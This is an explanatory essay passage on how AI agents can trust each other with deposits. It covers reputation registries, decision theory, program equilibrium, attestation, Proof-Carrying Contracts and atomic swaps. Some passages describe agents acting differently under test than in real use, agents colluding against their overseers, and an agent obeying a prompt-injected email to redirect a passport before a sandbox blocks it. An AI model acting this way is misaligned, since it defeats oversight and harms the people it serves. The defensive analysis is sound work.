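Xiong and colleagues did not show that anyone had lost money by trusting a false score, and the sums at stake were small. Among agents on Base whose income they could trace, the median had received 70 cents. The ratings may also contain some information. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations after adjustment, but did not show that one caused the other.

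### Repairing the registry

The rules on who may rate an agent have changed since the standard first appeared. The original draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required an agent to authorise a customer before that customer could rate it. Ethereum later published a text that kept this rule, limited scores to between 0 and 100, and acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. The January 2026 version allows negative numbers and decimals, as the *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* shows. In the contracts that Xiong and colleagues measured, anyone except an agent's owner or operators can rate it. This lets cheated customers complain without the agent's permission, but it also lets people who have never dealt with the agent rate it.

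The study recommends six changes:

- a standard test of whether an agent is live
- a fixed unit and range for each type of rating
- a median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence
- proof of a payment or task behind each rating
- a cost for rating that rises with the value at stake
- a limit on the combined influence of reviewers with the same source of money or the same verified identity

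Some of these changes would be easy to get around on their own. A median resists a few extreme ratings but fails once more than half are false, and flagged reviewers wrote over 90 per cent of the ratings on two of the chains. B could also produce proofs of payment by paying itself through other accounts, losing only the transaction fees unless a marketplace took a commission on each sale. Limits based on the source of money would push B to fund its false customers from several places. The changes would work better together, since B would then have to pay for each false customer and hide the link between them.

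*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, halves an agent's score if it has only one rating and counts the score in full if it has at least 1,024. At the prices in the study, that many ratings would cost less than 3 dollars on Base. The proposal also includes penalties that stay on record after an agent unlinks the identity that earned them. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a system that asks reviewers for evidence, gives recent ratings more weight and treats thin records with caution. Chard tested it in simulations that included lying and collusion.

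### Names for sale

B's operator can also sell a good name. In *What's in a Name?* (1999), the economist Steven Tadelis modelled a market in which firms can trade names without customers seeing the change of owner. He found that this trade is normal in such a market, and that good names do not go only to good firms. A capable firm won't pay much for another firm's name because it can build its own reputation.

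The same thing can happen with B's name, which attracts a deposit of 100 dollars every month. The future fees are worth 198 dollars to an honest buyer with a δ of 0.99, but this buyer would offer no more than 50 dollars if it could build an equally good name for that amount. A thief with a δ of 0.9 would be too impatient for a long wait, and would gain by paying anything under 90 dollars for a name it could use at once.

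The chance to sell its name can also make B more honest. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), Tadelis showed that owners close to retirement still have a reason to work hard if they can sell the firm's name. In its last month, B would return the deposit if the fee and the price of its name came to at least 100 dollars. A buyer would have to pay at least 98 dollars for the name, but the honest buyer above would offer only 50.

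Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The company RNWY, which sells non-transferable identities, warns that someone who buys a transferable identity inherits the credibility the agent has built up. Agent A can look for a transfer on the blockchain, but many transfers are innocent. One account in Xiong and colleagues' data, linked to the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 new identities and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses.

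Some sales would not appear in the registry's ownership record. Under ERC-8217, another Ethereum proposal, an owner can tie an agent's identity to another token. Whoever buys that token gains control of the agent, but the ERC-8004 ownership record stays the same, so A would have to check the second token as well. An operator could also hand over its secret keys privately, leaving no public trace, even if transfers were banned.

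### New models behind old names

A name can stay with the same owner while the model behind it changes. A software developer pointed out in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum that the language model is not part of an agent's signed identity.

Suppose B has returned 200 deposits in a row and then switches to a model that loses one deposit in 20. If one of the next 20 deposits goes missing, B's overall success rate falls only to 99.5 per cent. That is still well above the 97 per cent A needs, but A would now lose about 2 dollars per deposit on average.

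A could ignore all ratings from before the switch, but it would need a lot of new evidence. A model that only just met A's minimum would have about a 5 per cent chance of returning 102 deposits in a row, so A would want a run of about that length. With one deposit a month, this would take eight and a half years. If 102 customers shared their results, it could take a month. Because many agents run on the same model, depositors can also learn something about B's new model from other custodians that use it, though each operator adds its own instructions and tools. None of this evidence covers the risk that an operator takes the money itself.

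These precautions work only if A knows about the switch, and an operator may hide it. Remote attestation, which gives hardware evidence of which program B is running, could reveal the switch. ERC-8004 provides for such evidence in a third registry, meant for independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of that registry on any of the three chains.

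## Can an agent bind itself in advance to return what it holds?

Future fees and a good reputation only discourage theft, and they have little effect in a single deal between strangers. B could instead try to make theft impossible, or convince A before the deposit that it will return the money however much it could gain by keeping it. Anything that removes or penalises a later option is a commitment device. B could post a bond that it would forfeit if it kept the money, or it might commit itself through the way it reasons, code that A can read, or software that limits what it can do.

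In *Reasons and persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight and the only other driver is a stranger. He offers the stranger a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until they arrive. Once he is home, paying won't benefit him. He also can't lie convincingly, so if he expects to refuse, the stranger will see that his promise is false and drive on.

Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. In the running example, A is the driver and B is the traveller. A's deposit corresponds to the lift, and B's returning it corresponds to the reward the traveller promised. B gets what it wants first, and would then gain more by breaking its promise than by keeping it.

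### What B should do, according to three theories

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act that will have the best effects from that moment on. In a single deal, B would therefore keep the money, so A makes no deposit. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) finds that a traveller who follows causal decision theory always refuses to pay.

The same theory does favour commitment devices. B could cause A to make the deposit by becoming unable to steal before A decides, and this would be worth up to 2 dollars to B. Parfit thought it could be rational to make yourself trustworthy, even if keeping your word would later be irrational.

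Under functional decision theory, B asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result, counting everything that depends on that procedure, including A's forecast of B's behaviour. If the procedure outputs "keep", A has probably foreseen it, and B gets no deposit. If it outputs "return", B probably gets the deposit and earns its fee. B should therefore return the money even without a commitment device, provided A's forecasts are accurate enough.

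The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion with different arguments. McClennen's "resolute" chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if a different act looks better at the last step. Gauthier argued that it is rational to honour an assurance if giving and honouring it leaves you better off than giving none. B earns 2 dollars by taking the deposit and returning it, and nothing without a deposit, so on both views it should return the money.

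The main objection is that A has already made the deposit by the last day, so returning the money costs B 98 dollars and can't affect whether A makes it. B's plan may have been a good one to adopt, but critics deny that this gives B a reason to carry it out now.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) answers with the transparent Newcomb problem. An agent sees two clear boxes, one holding 1,000 dollars and the other a million. A reliable predictor filled the second box only because it expected the agent to leave the first one alone. Most people who have studied the problem think the agent should take both boxes, since the money is already there. But some of them also think the traveller should pay the driver, and the paper argues that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the 1,000 dollars. It suggests that the moral overtones of the desert story may explain why people judge the two cases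 differently, and gives little weight to intuitions that change with the framing.

A defender of causal decision theory could reply that these puzzles are rigged, since anyone can invent a situation that punishes the followers of a particular theory. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that most people think a fair problem should depend on how the agent behaves, not on which theory it follows. The problem here is fair by that standard, because A cares only whether B would return the money.

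In practice A needs to know what B will do, but a model may not follow any of these theories consistently. Even an agent that followed functional decision theory perfectly would not always be honest, because it would gain more by stealing if A's forecasts were little better than guesses.

### How accurately A must read B

Let *p* be the probability that A reads B's disposition correctly. A then makes a deposit with an honest B with probability *p*, and with a thief with probability 1 − *p*. An honest B expects to earn 2*p* dollars and a thief expects 100(1 − *p*), so honesty pays only if

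2*p* > 100(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must exceed 100/102, or about 98 per cent. At 99 per cent, honesty is worth 1.98 dollars to B and theft 1.00. At 95 per cent, honesty is worth 1.90 and theft 5.00.

The traveller in the desert has a much stronger incentive to be honest than B does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* sets the cost of being left behind at a million dollars and the driver's reward at $1,000. The lift is therefore worth a thousand times what the traveller would save by cheating, so honesty is the better choice even if the driver reads faces only slightly better than a coin toss. B's fee, by contrast, is a fiftieth of what it could steal.

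A's two mistakes, rejecting honest custodians and accepting thieves, also have very different effects. If A rejects half of all honest custodians, it halves what honesty is worth to them. Even if A accepts every honest custodian, it must accept fewer than one thief in 50 for honesty to yield more than theft.

Even if A's inspection is 98 per cent accurate, that may not be enough for A to make a deposit. At that accuracy, an honest custodian is about 50 times as likely to pass as a thief is. A needs a 97 per cent chance of getting its money back, so at least 40 per cent of the custodians it inspects must be honest. If only 10 per cent were honest, a custodian that passed would still have a 15 per cent chance of being a thief.

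### Code that A can read

A would find it hard to reach this accuracy by asking B questions, but A may be able to read the code that controls the money. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be open to one another in a way people can't. When only B holds value, the code can be very simple. It makes no payments until day 30, then sends 100 dollars to A's address. A has to check that the code does this, that B is running it, and that nobody can move the money some other way. B doesn't need to know anything about A's code.

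The problem is harder when each side holds something that belongs to the other. Suppose B holds A's 100 dollars while A holds B's tokens, also worth 100 dollars. At the end of the month each decides whether to return what it holds, without seeing what the other has done. Each is 3 dollars better off if both return everything.

| | B returns A's money | B keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **A returns B's tokens** | Both gain 3 | A loses 100, B gains 100 |
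| **A keeps them** | A gains 100, B loses 100 | Both gain 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side gains by keeping what it holds, whatever the other does, yet both would be happier if both returned everything than if neither did. If A runs a program that always returns the tokens, B can keep the money and still get the tokens. A needs a program that returns the tokens only if B's program will return the money.

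In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs that read each other's code before acting, where neither side can gain by submitting a different program. His example program returns what it holds if the other program is an exact copy, and otherwise keeps it. If both agents use this program, each gains 3 dollars. An agent that switches to another program gets nothing back, so it can't gain anything.

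Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind can support any result the players could achieve, provided each player does at least as well as it could if the others tried to minimise its payoff. The result need not be fair. For example, A's program could keep B's tokens at random about 2.9 per cent of the time, and B would still do no better by refusing to take part.

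Exact copying is also fragile. On AXRP, Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space in one program would break the agreement. It would also break if one program used "if the programs differ, keep; otherwise return" in place of "if they match, return; otherwise keep".

### Two programs that prove each other honest

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that can cooperate with programs written differently from itself. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will return what it holds. If FairBot finds a proof, it returns what it holds too. Otherwise, it doesn't.

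When two FairBots meet, both return everything, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. To see why, let *X* be the statement "A's program returns the tokens", *Y* the statement "B's program returns the money", and □*X* the statement "there is a proof of *X*".

1. From the code of the two programs, □*Y* implies *X*, and □*X* implies *Y*.
2. A proof of "*X* and *Y*" also gives a proof of each part, so □(*X* and *Y*) implies both □*X* and □*Y*.
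3. Putting these together, □(*X* and *Y*) implies *X* and *Y*. In other words, if there is a proof that both programs return everything, they do.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, the statement is true", it can also prove the statement itself. It can therefore prove "*X* and *Y*".
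5. Each program finds the proof it is looking for and returns what it holds.

Step 3 is unusual because a system of this kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can do so for this statement because the programs act on the proof and make the statement true. FairBot is also safe against a thief, assuming that the axioms prove only true statements. If B's program will keep the money, no proof exists that it will return the money, so A's program keeps the tokens.

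A program could instead return what it holds unless it can prove that the other will keep what it holds. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that two copies of this program both keep everything, because the same theorem now supplies a proof that they will, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, it returns what it holds and FairBot does not.

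Barasz and colleagues consider it a weakness that FairBot returns property to a program that would return what it holds no matter what. Their improved version, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot would therefore keep the property of a custodian that always returns what it holds. This scores well in a game, but a depositor would prefer FairBot.

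In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simpler method that needs no proofs. His program returns what it holds with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies the result. If both sides use this method, each simulated program may start another simulation, but eventually one returns what it holds without running a simulation. Every program further up the chain copies that choice, so both sides always return what they hold.

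In the exchange between A and B, a program that always keeps what it holds gains 100 dollars with probability ε, while an honest one earns 3 dollars. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable only if ε is at most 3 per cent. If ε is 1 per cent, the dishonest program expects to gain 1 dollar, and each chain of simulations takes 100 runs on average. The method can also fail with three or more agents, because each simulation can start two others and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations can go.

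### Why this does not work directly for language models

FairBot is only a few lines of code, so a proof can cover every step, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule about returning deposits. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. B's output also depends on the instructions its operator writes and the messages it reads. B may read thousands of messages during the month, and any of them could change what it does on the last day.

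If A confirms that B runs a model A has already tested, A has better evidence about B. But unlike an exact copy of Tennenholtz's program, that model doesn't bind B to anything.

Simulation looks more promising, because A doesn't need to understand a model to run it. But A would need B's model, its instructions and everything it will have read by the end of the month, which B's operator may not want to share. Oesterheld makes the same point about trading firms, which have good reason to keep competitors from learning how their programs work.

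B must also behave in the simulation as it would with real money. Duclaux and colleagues note that if A sees only how B behaves in tests, B can behave differently everywhere else. Tests can deter theft only if B can't tell them from real deposits. The researchers also prove, more generally, that if each agent could swap its program for one that looks the same to the other agent but acts differently, inspection adds no new equilibria in which the agents don't randomise. A and B would then both keep what they hold.

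Making agents more transparent also carries a risk, because agents that can trust each other with deposits may be able to collude against the people who oversee them. Duclaux and colleagues, who had such collusion in mind, found that more transparency led to more cooperation in simulated prisoner's dilemmas.

### What remote attestation shows

Reading B's code is useful only if B is running it. Remote attestation can provide evidence of this. When a program starts inside a protected area of a suitable processor, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. If A includes a fresh random number in its request, B can't answer with an old signed fingerprint.

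The fingerprint must cover the model and its instructions to reveal a change of model. Even then, attestation lets A identify the program but can't show how the model will behave. If the model is free to send A's money anywhere, it could still steal it.

Attestation works much better for a small program that creates the wallet key inside the protected area, never releases it, and can pay no one but A. Once A has checked that code, B's disposition no longer matters. A still relies on the chip maker and on the hardware's resistance to attack. A also relies on the operator to keep the machine running, because the key would be lost with the machine.

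### Proof-Carrying Contracts

A program that can only pay A is enough for simple storage. But many custodians have to use the money, for example to buy goods or book a trip, and a fixed program may be too rigid for this. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that lets a language model make its own decisions but checks every action against an agreed contract.

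The two parties write the contract in a formal language. The contract lists the relevant facts, such as balances and bookings, and the tools the agent may use. Its clauses must hold at all times. It also sets a goal that, once met, releases the agent's payment, and the conditions under which the client gets a refund.

The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which keeps the money, passwords and documents out of its reach. To do anything in the outside world, the agent must ask the Airlock to use a tool and attach a proof that the action will respect the contract. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. Let *D*(*s*, *s*′) mean that the tool could take the system from state *s* to state *s*′, and let *C*(*s*′) mean that state *s*′ satisfies every clause. The agent must prove that

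for every *s*′, if *D*(*s*, *s*′) then *C*(*s*′).

The proof must cover every state *s* that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent has been able to see, and every stage of the action, such as a payment still in progress. The agent must also show that the tool's description applies to the situation. Without this requirement, a tool with no described effects would pass automatically.

A small program then checks the proof. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message and can try again. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the agent does most of the work. It can get help from another model, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it.

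The world may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock runs a control routine between actions that can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each request sets a limit on the number of these control steps, and its proof must hold throughout those steps. The request expires if it exceeds the limit.

### A trip, a passport and 300 euros

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The Airlock holds the family's passport and a payment of 300 euros for the agency. The contract has three clauses:

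- Total spending on the trip, including fees, may not exceed 2,000 euros.
- Every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The passport may go only to the consulate.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties choose a model and a prompt in advance and agree to accept the model's ratings.

The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one, and the hotel scores 5. The agent asks again and gets the same score, because the system reuses recorded ratings. It then finds a hotel that scores 8 and books it for 900 euros.

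Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a new address, and it tries to obey. The Airlock can't recognise this as a prompt injection, but it blocks the request because the address is not the consulate's. The agent also tries to collect the 300 euros before the visa arrives, and fails. Once the rooms are booked and the visa is granted, the agent can prove that it has met the goal. The Airlock then pays the agency without asking the family, so the family can't take the finished work and refuse to pay. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

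A fixed limit of 600 euros a night would also have kept the trip within budget, but it would have ruled out the 900-euro room. With proofs, the agent can spend 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the others, because the total of 1,900 euros is within budget.

### Using the system for A's deposit

If B only has to store the 100 dollars, the Airlock can hold the money, allow payments only to A, and return it to A on day 30. B then has nothing to do, so an ordinary escrow would work just as well.

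The system is more useful if A gives B the 100 dollars to buy computing time. One of the paper's worked examples shows how to enforce such a budget. The Airlock records the most that a seller may charge before it orders the payment, and it never removes the entry. Say B has authorised payments of up to 40 and 50 dollars, and the sellers have charged only 30 in total. If B asks to spend another 20, the Airlock refuses, because the sellers could still charge the full 90 dollars and the new payment would bring the total to 110. This also protects A from charges that arrive after the contract ends.

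### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, once a contract has started, its clauses hold until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. A standard contract can have only one of three outcomes: it never starts, it pays out after the agent has met the goal, or it stops because one of the agreed conditions for ending it has occurred. If there is a deadline, either the payout or the closing procedure must begin by then. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a bank will complete the transfer. The proofs have passed a check in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify.

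These results hold even if the agent is malicious, but they depend on seven assumptions about its environment. The table gives an example of how each assumption could fail if B were spending A's money.

| Assumption | What must be true | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets B prove something false |
| Coverage | Each tool's description includes everything the tool can do | A tool described as making one payment sometimes makes two |
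| Initialisation and control | The contract starts within its clauses, and the control routine keeps it there | The routine waits too long to start a refund |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as designed | The host changes the recipient after the check |
| Fidelity | The Airlock's records match the world | A seller charges more than its limit |
| Adequacy | The clauses express the protection A wants | B buys from a seller that its own operator controls |
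| Isolation | B can act only through the Airlock | B's operator has another copy of the wallet key |

Remote attestation can provide evidence that the host is running the published Airlock software, but it does not show whether a seller respects its limits or A has chosen the right clauses.

None of the assumptions concerns B's honesty, so A no longer needs to judge B's disposition with 98 per cent accuracy, but it does need confidence in the rest of the system. If the seven assumptions were independent and A lost the whole deposit when any one failed, each would have to hold with a probability of about 99.6 per cent to give A its 97 per cent chance. But A can reuse the evidence for them across many contracts and agents, whereas it would have to judge the disposition of each new custodian.

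The clauses may be the hardest part to get right. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause and deliver a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to win a good rating from the model that both sides agreed to trust. The researchers suggest using other agents to draft contracts and search for loopholes before anyone signs.

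An honest agent may also fail to find a proof before its request expires, and then it can't do the job even though the action was safe. Ciliberto and colleagues have published their code and proofs, but they have not yet measured how often agents find proofs in time or what the whole process costs. Cost matters for small deposits. A gains only 3 dollars from a successful month, so it could not pay for a new contract each time and would need a standard one that many depositors share.

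## Can an exchange be arranged so that neither side ever holds much?

Fees, reputation and self-binding are all ways to make it safe for B to hold 100 dollars. In a trade, the two sides can sometimes avoid the problem by making sure that neither ever holds much that belongs or is owed to the other. The simplest way is to deliver and pay in instalments.

### Ten units, one at a time

*Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) studies how software agents could complete an exchange that nobody enforces. Its method splits the goods and the payment into parts so that, at every step, each agent gains more by finishing the deal than by leaving with what it already has.

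Suppose a buyer orders ten units of data. Each unit is worth 12 dollars to the buyer, costs the seller 8 and sells for 10. The seller delivers one unit, the buyer pays for it, and they move on to the next. The buyer never owes more than 10 dollars, although the whole order costs 100. The seller has no reason to leave early if it expects payment, since each further unit earns it 2 dollars. The buyer has less reason to pay as the order nears its end, because it would lose fewer future units by defaulting.

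| Unit just delivered | Buyer saves by not paying | Buyer forgoes on later units |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 18 |
| Fifth | 10 | 10 |
| Sixth | 10 | 8 |
| Tenth | 10 | 0 |

After the sixth unit, the buyer would do better to leave without paying. The deal never gets that far, though, because both sides know which round is last. They expect cooperation to fail in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

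A penalty from outside the deal solves this problem. If the buyer would lose 10 dollars by leaving, through a forfeited bond or a damaged reputation, the buyer gains nothing by refusing to pay for any unit, including the tenth. If the seller can divide the same order into 100 units, each a tenth of the size, the buyer never owes more than 1 dollar, so a penalty of 1 dollar is enough.

The penalty therefore has to match the size of one instalment, not the whole order. This makes instalments useful between agents that can replace their reputations cheaply. If the buyer could replace its reputation for 30 cents, the seller could still deliver the order safely in 334 parts.

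### Larger instalments first

The instalments don't have to be equal. At any point in the deal, let *v* be the value to the buyer of everything the seller has yet to deliver, *c* the seller's cost of supplying it, and *r* the money the buyer has yet to pay. Leaving costs the buyer a penalty *D*<sub>B</sub> and the seller a penalty *D*<sub>S</sub>. The buyer stays if *v* − *r* ≥ −*D*<sub>B</sub>, and the seller stays if *r* − *c* ≥ −*D*<sub>S</sub>. Both stay if

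*c* − *D*<sub>S</sub> ≤ *r* ≤ *v* + *D*<sub>B</sub>.

A delivery lowers *v* and *c* but does not change *r*. The money outstanding must therefore be high enough to keep the seller in the deal just before the delivery, and low enough to keep the buyer in just after it. Both are possible only if

cost of the instalment ≤ joint gains still to come after it + *D*<sub>B</sub> + *D*<sub>S</sub>.

No gains remain after the last instalment, so the penalties must cover its full cost. Earlier instalments can be larger because both agents still have future gains to lose. In the example, every dollar the seller spends creates 50 cents of joint gain. With penalties of 1 dollar in total, the last instalment can cost the seller 1 dollar, the one before it 1.50 and the one before that 2.25. At this rate, the whole order takes ten instalments instead of 100 equal ones. The buyer must also pay the seller's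 profit early, so that near the end it owes only the seller's remaining costs.

A depositor that doesn't know its partner has reason to start small and raise the stakes, as Watson's model showed. But a deal with a fixed end needs its smallest instalments last, so an agent that faces both problems should put the large instalments in the middle.

*eMediator* (Sandholm, 1999) describes a planner for such deals. The user enters how the buyer's value and the seller's cost build up as delivery proceeds, and how much each side would give up to protect its reputation. The planner looks for a safe division with as few parts as possible, and warns the user if there is none. If the goods are all different, the user must enter figures for every combination the seller might have delivered so far, or 1,024 for ten goods. Sandholm and Lesser found a fast way to order independent parts safely, but showed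 that no fast method works in general when the parts depend on one another.

The planner needs accurate figures, but an agent might exaggerate its costs to get better terms. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* (Sandholm and Wang, 2002) presents a negotiation protocol for agents that don't know each other's costs. The protocol lets them choose the best safe method of exchange and gives them no reason to lie.

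Some goods, such as a password or a program that runs only when complete, can't be split into useful parts. In *Defection-free exchange mechanisms based on an entry fee imposition*, Matsubara and Yokoo (2002) studied trades of indivisible goods for money in which each trader pays a fee to enter the market. Two of their three mechanisms lower the fee needed to deter cheating by combining several deals and controlling the order of deliveries and payments. The third uses another agent as an intermediary.

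The inequality above shows why combining deals lowers the penalties needed. If two agents trade only a file that costs 80 dollars to make and can't be split, they need penalties of 80 dollars. If they also agree on the ten-unit order, and the seller delivers the file first, 40 dollars of joint gains are still to come, so penalties of 40 dollars are enough.

Paying in instalments also costs money to run, since the agents must make and check many small payments. Sandholm reported that escrow companies charged about 5 per cent of the contract price, or 5 dollars on a 100-dollar order. Splitting that order into 100 instalments therefore saves money only if handling each payment costs less than 5 cents. The signed vouchers in x402's batch method would help keep that cost down.

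### Why two agents can't guarantee a fair swap

Instalments make it unprofitable to leave early, but a buyer can still do so by mistake, out of spite or because an attacker has hijacked it. A guarantee would have to hold however the other side behaved. Computer scientists call this problem fair exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, set three requirements for a solution:

- If both parties follow the rules, want the trade and offer what they promised, the trade succeeds.
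- A party that follows the rules always reaches a definite end, either success or cancellation.
- If anyone cheats, no honest party gains or loses anything valuable.

Two parties can't meet all three requirements on their own. Even and Yacobi proved this in 1980, and Pagnia and colleagues set out the argument. Suppose A and B have a method that works and exchange messages in rounds.

1. In some round, A must receive the message that first gives it enough of B's item to use.
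2. B doesn't trust A, so it sends that message only if it already has enough of A's item.
3. B therefore had A's item in an earlier round, when A did not yet have B's.
4. If B had stopped in that earlier round, it would have had both items. The method is therefore not fair.

The argument also applies to items sent in tiny pieces, because one agent must still be the first to have enough. Faster communication doesn't help either. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible even in a network with reliable timing, unless there is a participant that everyone trusts from the start.

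A simple solution is for both agents to send their items to a trusted third party, which checks them and passes each one to the other side. But the third party then has custody of both items in every trade, and no trade can go ahead while it is offline.

### Calling in a third party only after a dispute

*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1998) reduced the third party's role. The method is called optimistic because the third party acts only if someone cheats or crashes. In the paper's example, one side has an electronic cheque and the other an electronic airline ticket, both of which are digital signatures.

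The method depends on a kind of encryption that works like a locked box. Only the third party, T, can open the box, but the recipient can check from the outside that it contains the right signature. A normal trade has four steps:

1. A sends B its signature in a locked box.
2. B checks the box and sends A its own signature in another.
3. A checks B's box and sends its signature unlocked.
4. B checks the signature and sends its own unlocked.

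If either agent stops, the other can go to T.

| What goes wrong | What the other agent does | What T does |
|---|---|---|
| B sends no valid box | A asks to cancel | Records the cancellation and refuses to open any box for this trade |
| A sends its box but not its signature | B gives T its own signature | Opens A's box for B and keeps B's signature for A |
| B gets A's signature but doesn't send its own | A gives T B's box | Opens the box for A |

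If B collects A's signature from T before A asks to cancel, T gives A the signature that B left behind. T deals with requests one at a time and keeps a record, so both agents get what they wanted or neither does. B can't cancel in A's name, because cancelling requires a secret number that A chose at the start.

Earlier optimistic methods used deadlines. With a long deadline, an honest party could wait a long time for nothing, and with a short one, it could lose its item if the network was slow. In this method, either agent can end the trade at any time by contacting T. A typical exchange takes a few rounds of messages and a few kilobytes of data.

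A and B must still trust T. If T conspired with B, it could open A's box and give A nothing in return. The proof of fairness also depends on T eventually answering. But one T can serve a very large number of agents, since it works only on the trades that fail.

T can repair a failed trade only if it can supply the missing item or undo the transfer of the other one. Pagnia and colleagues use this to decide who should go first. If T can reverse a payment, the buyer should pay first. If T has a locked copy of the seller's file, the seller can wait for the money before sending the file. When T can do neither, the agents may have to settle for collecting evidence and starting a dispute later, which *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* calls weak fairness.

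### An atomic swap, step by step

A blockchain can also act as the third party, as *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) points out. If both assets are on the same blockchain, one smart contract can take them in and swap them. Swapping assets on separate blockchains is harder, because a contract on one can't read data on the other. An atomic swap solves this with a pair of contracts that the same secret unlocks. According to *Atomic Commitment Across Blockchains* (2019), Nolan proposed the version for two parties and Herlihy extended it to larger groups.

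The contracts use a hash function, which turns a secret into a string of digits called its hash. Anyone with the secret can calculate the hash, but nobody can work out the secret from the hash. A hash time-locked contract transfers an asset to a named party if that party presents the secret before a deadline, and otherwise returns the asset to its owner.

Suppose A has 100 dollars' worth of coins on one blockchain and wants 100 dollars' worth of B's tokens on another. Herlihy measured the deadlines in units of Δ, which *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps with Improved Space and Local Time Complexity* (2019) defines as enough time for one party to publish or change a contract and the other to notice. In this example, Δ is one hour.

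1. In the first hour, A picks a random secret and calculates its hash. It locks its coins in a contract that will pay B if B presents the secret before the end of hour four. After that, A can take the coins back.
2. In the second hour, B checks A's contract and locks its tokens in a contract with the same hash. This one will pay A if A presents the secret before the end of hour three. After that, B can take the tokens back.
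3. In the third hour, A presents the secret to B's contract and collects the tokens. The secret is now public.
4. In the fourth hour, B copies the secret, presents it to A's contract and collects the coins.

If B never locks its tokens, A gets its coins back after hour four. If A never reveals the secret, both get their own assets back. Neither agent ever holds anything that belongs to the other, because the contracts hold both assets until the swap succeeds or fails.

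The extra hour on A's contract protects B. If both contracts expired at the end of hour three, A could reveal the secret in the last minute and leave B no time to use it. A would then have the tokens and could also take back its coins.

B can suffer the same loss even with the right deadlines if it is offline throughout the fourth hour. An atomic swap is safe only for an agent that acts on time, so a crash, a congested blockchain or maintenance by its operator could cost B 100 dollars. Longer deadlines would make this less likely but also lock up both assets for longer.

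Swaps with more than two parties can need more complicated contracts. In Herlihy's 2018 model, the parties are points on a diagram and each transfer is an arrow from one to another. His general method required the contracts to solve hard problems about the diagram. His simpler method needed only hash time-locked contracts (HTLCs), but it worked only for some diagrams. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (Clark, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) identifies exactly which swaps these simple contracts can handle.

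### A free option for the agent with the secret

Once B has locked its tokens, A has until the end of hour three to decide whether to go ahead, and B can't withdraw. A can reveal the secret and buy the tokens at the old price if they rise, or stay silent and get its coins back if they fall. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (Mazumdar, 2022) compares this to an American call option, a right to buy at a fixed price at any time before a set date. Investors normally pay for such a right, but A gets it free.

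Suppose the tokens are equally likely to be worth 102 or 98 dollars when A has to decide. A gains 2 dollars if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, so the option is worth 1 dollar to A on average and costs B the same amount. If prices move at random, waiting four times as long roughly doubles A's average gain and B's average loss. Han, Lin and Yu priced the option in 2019 with a standard finance model that represents a price as a series of small rises and falls.

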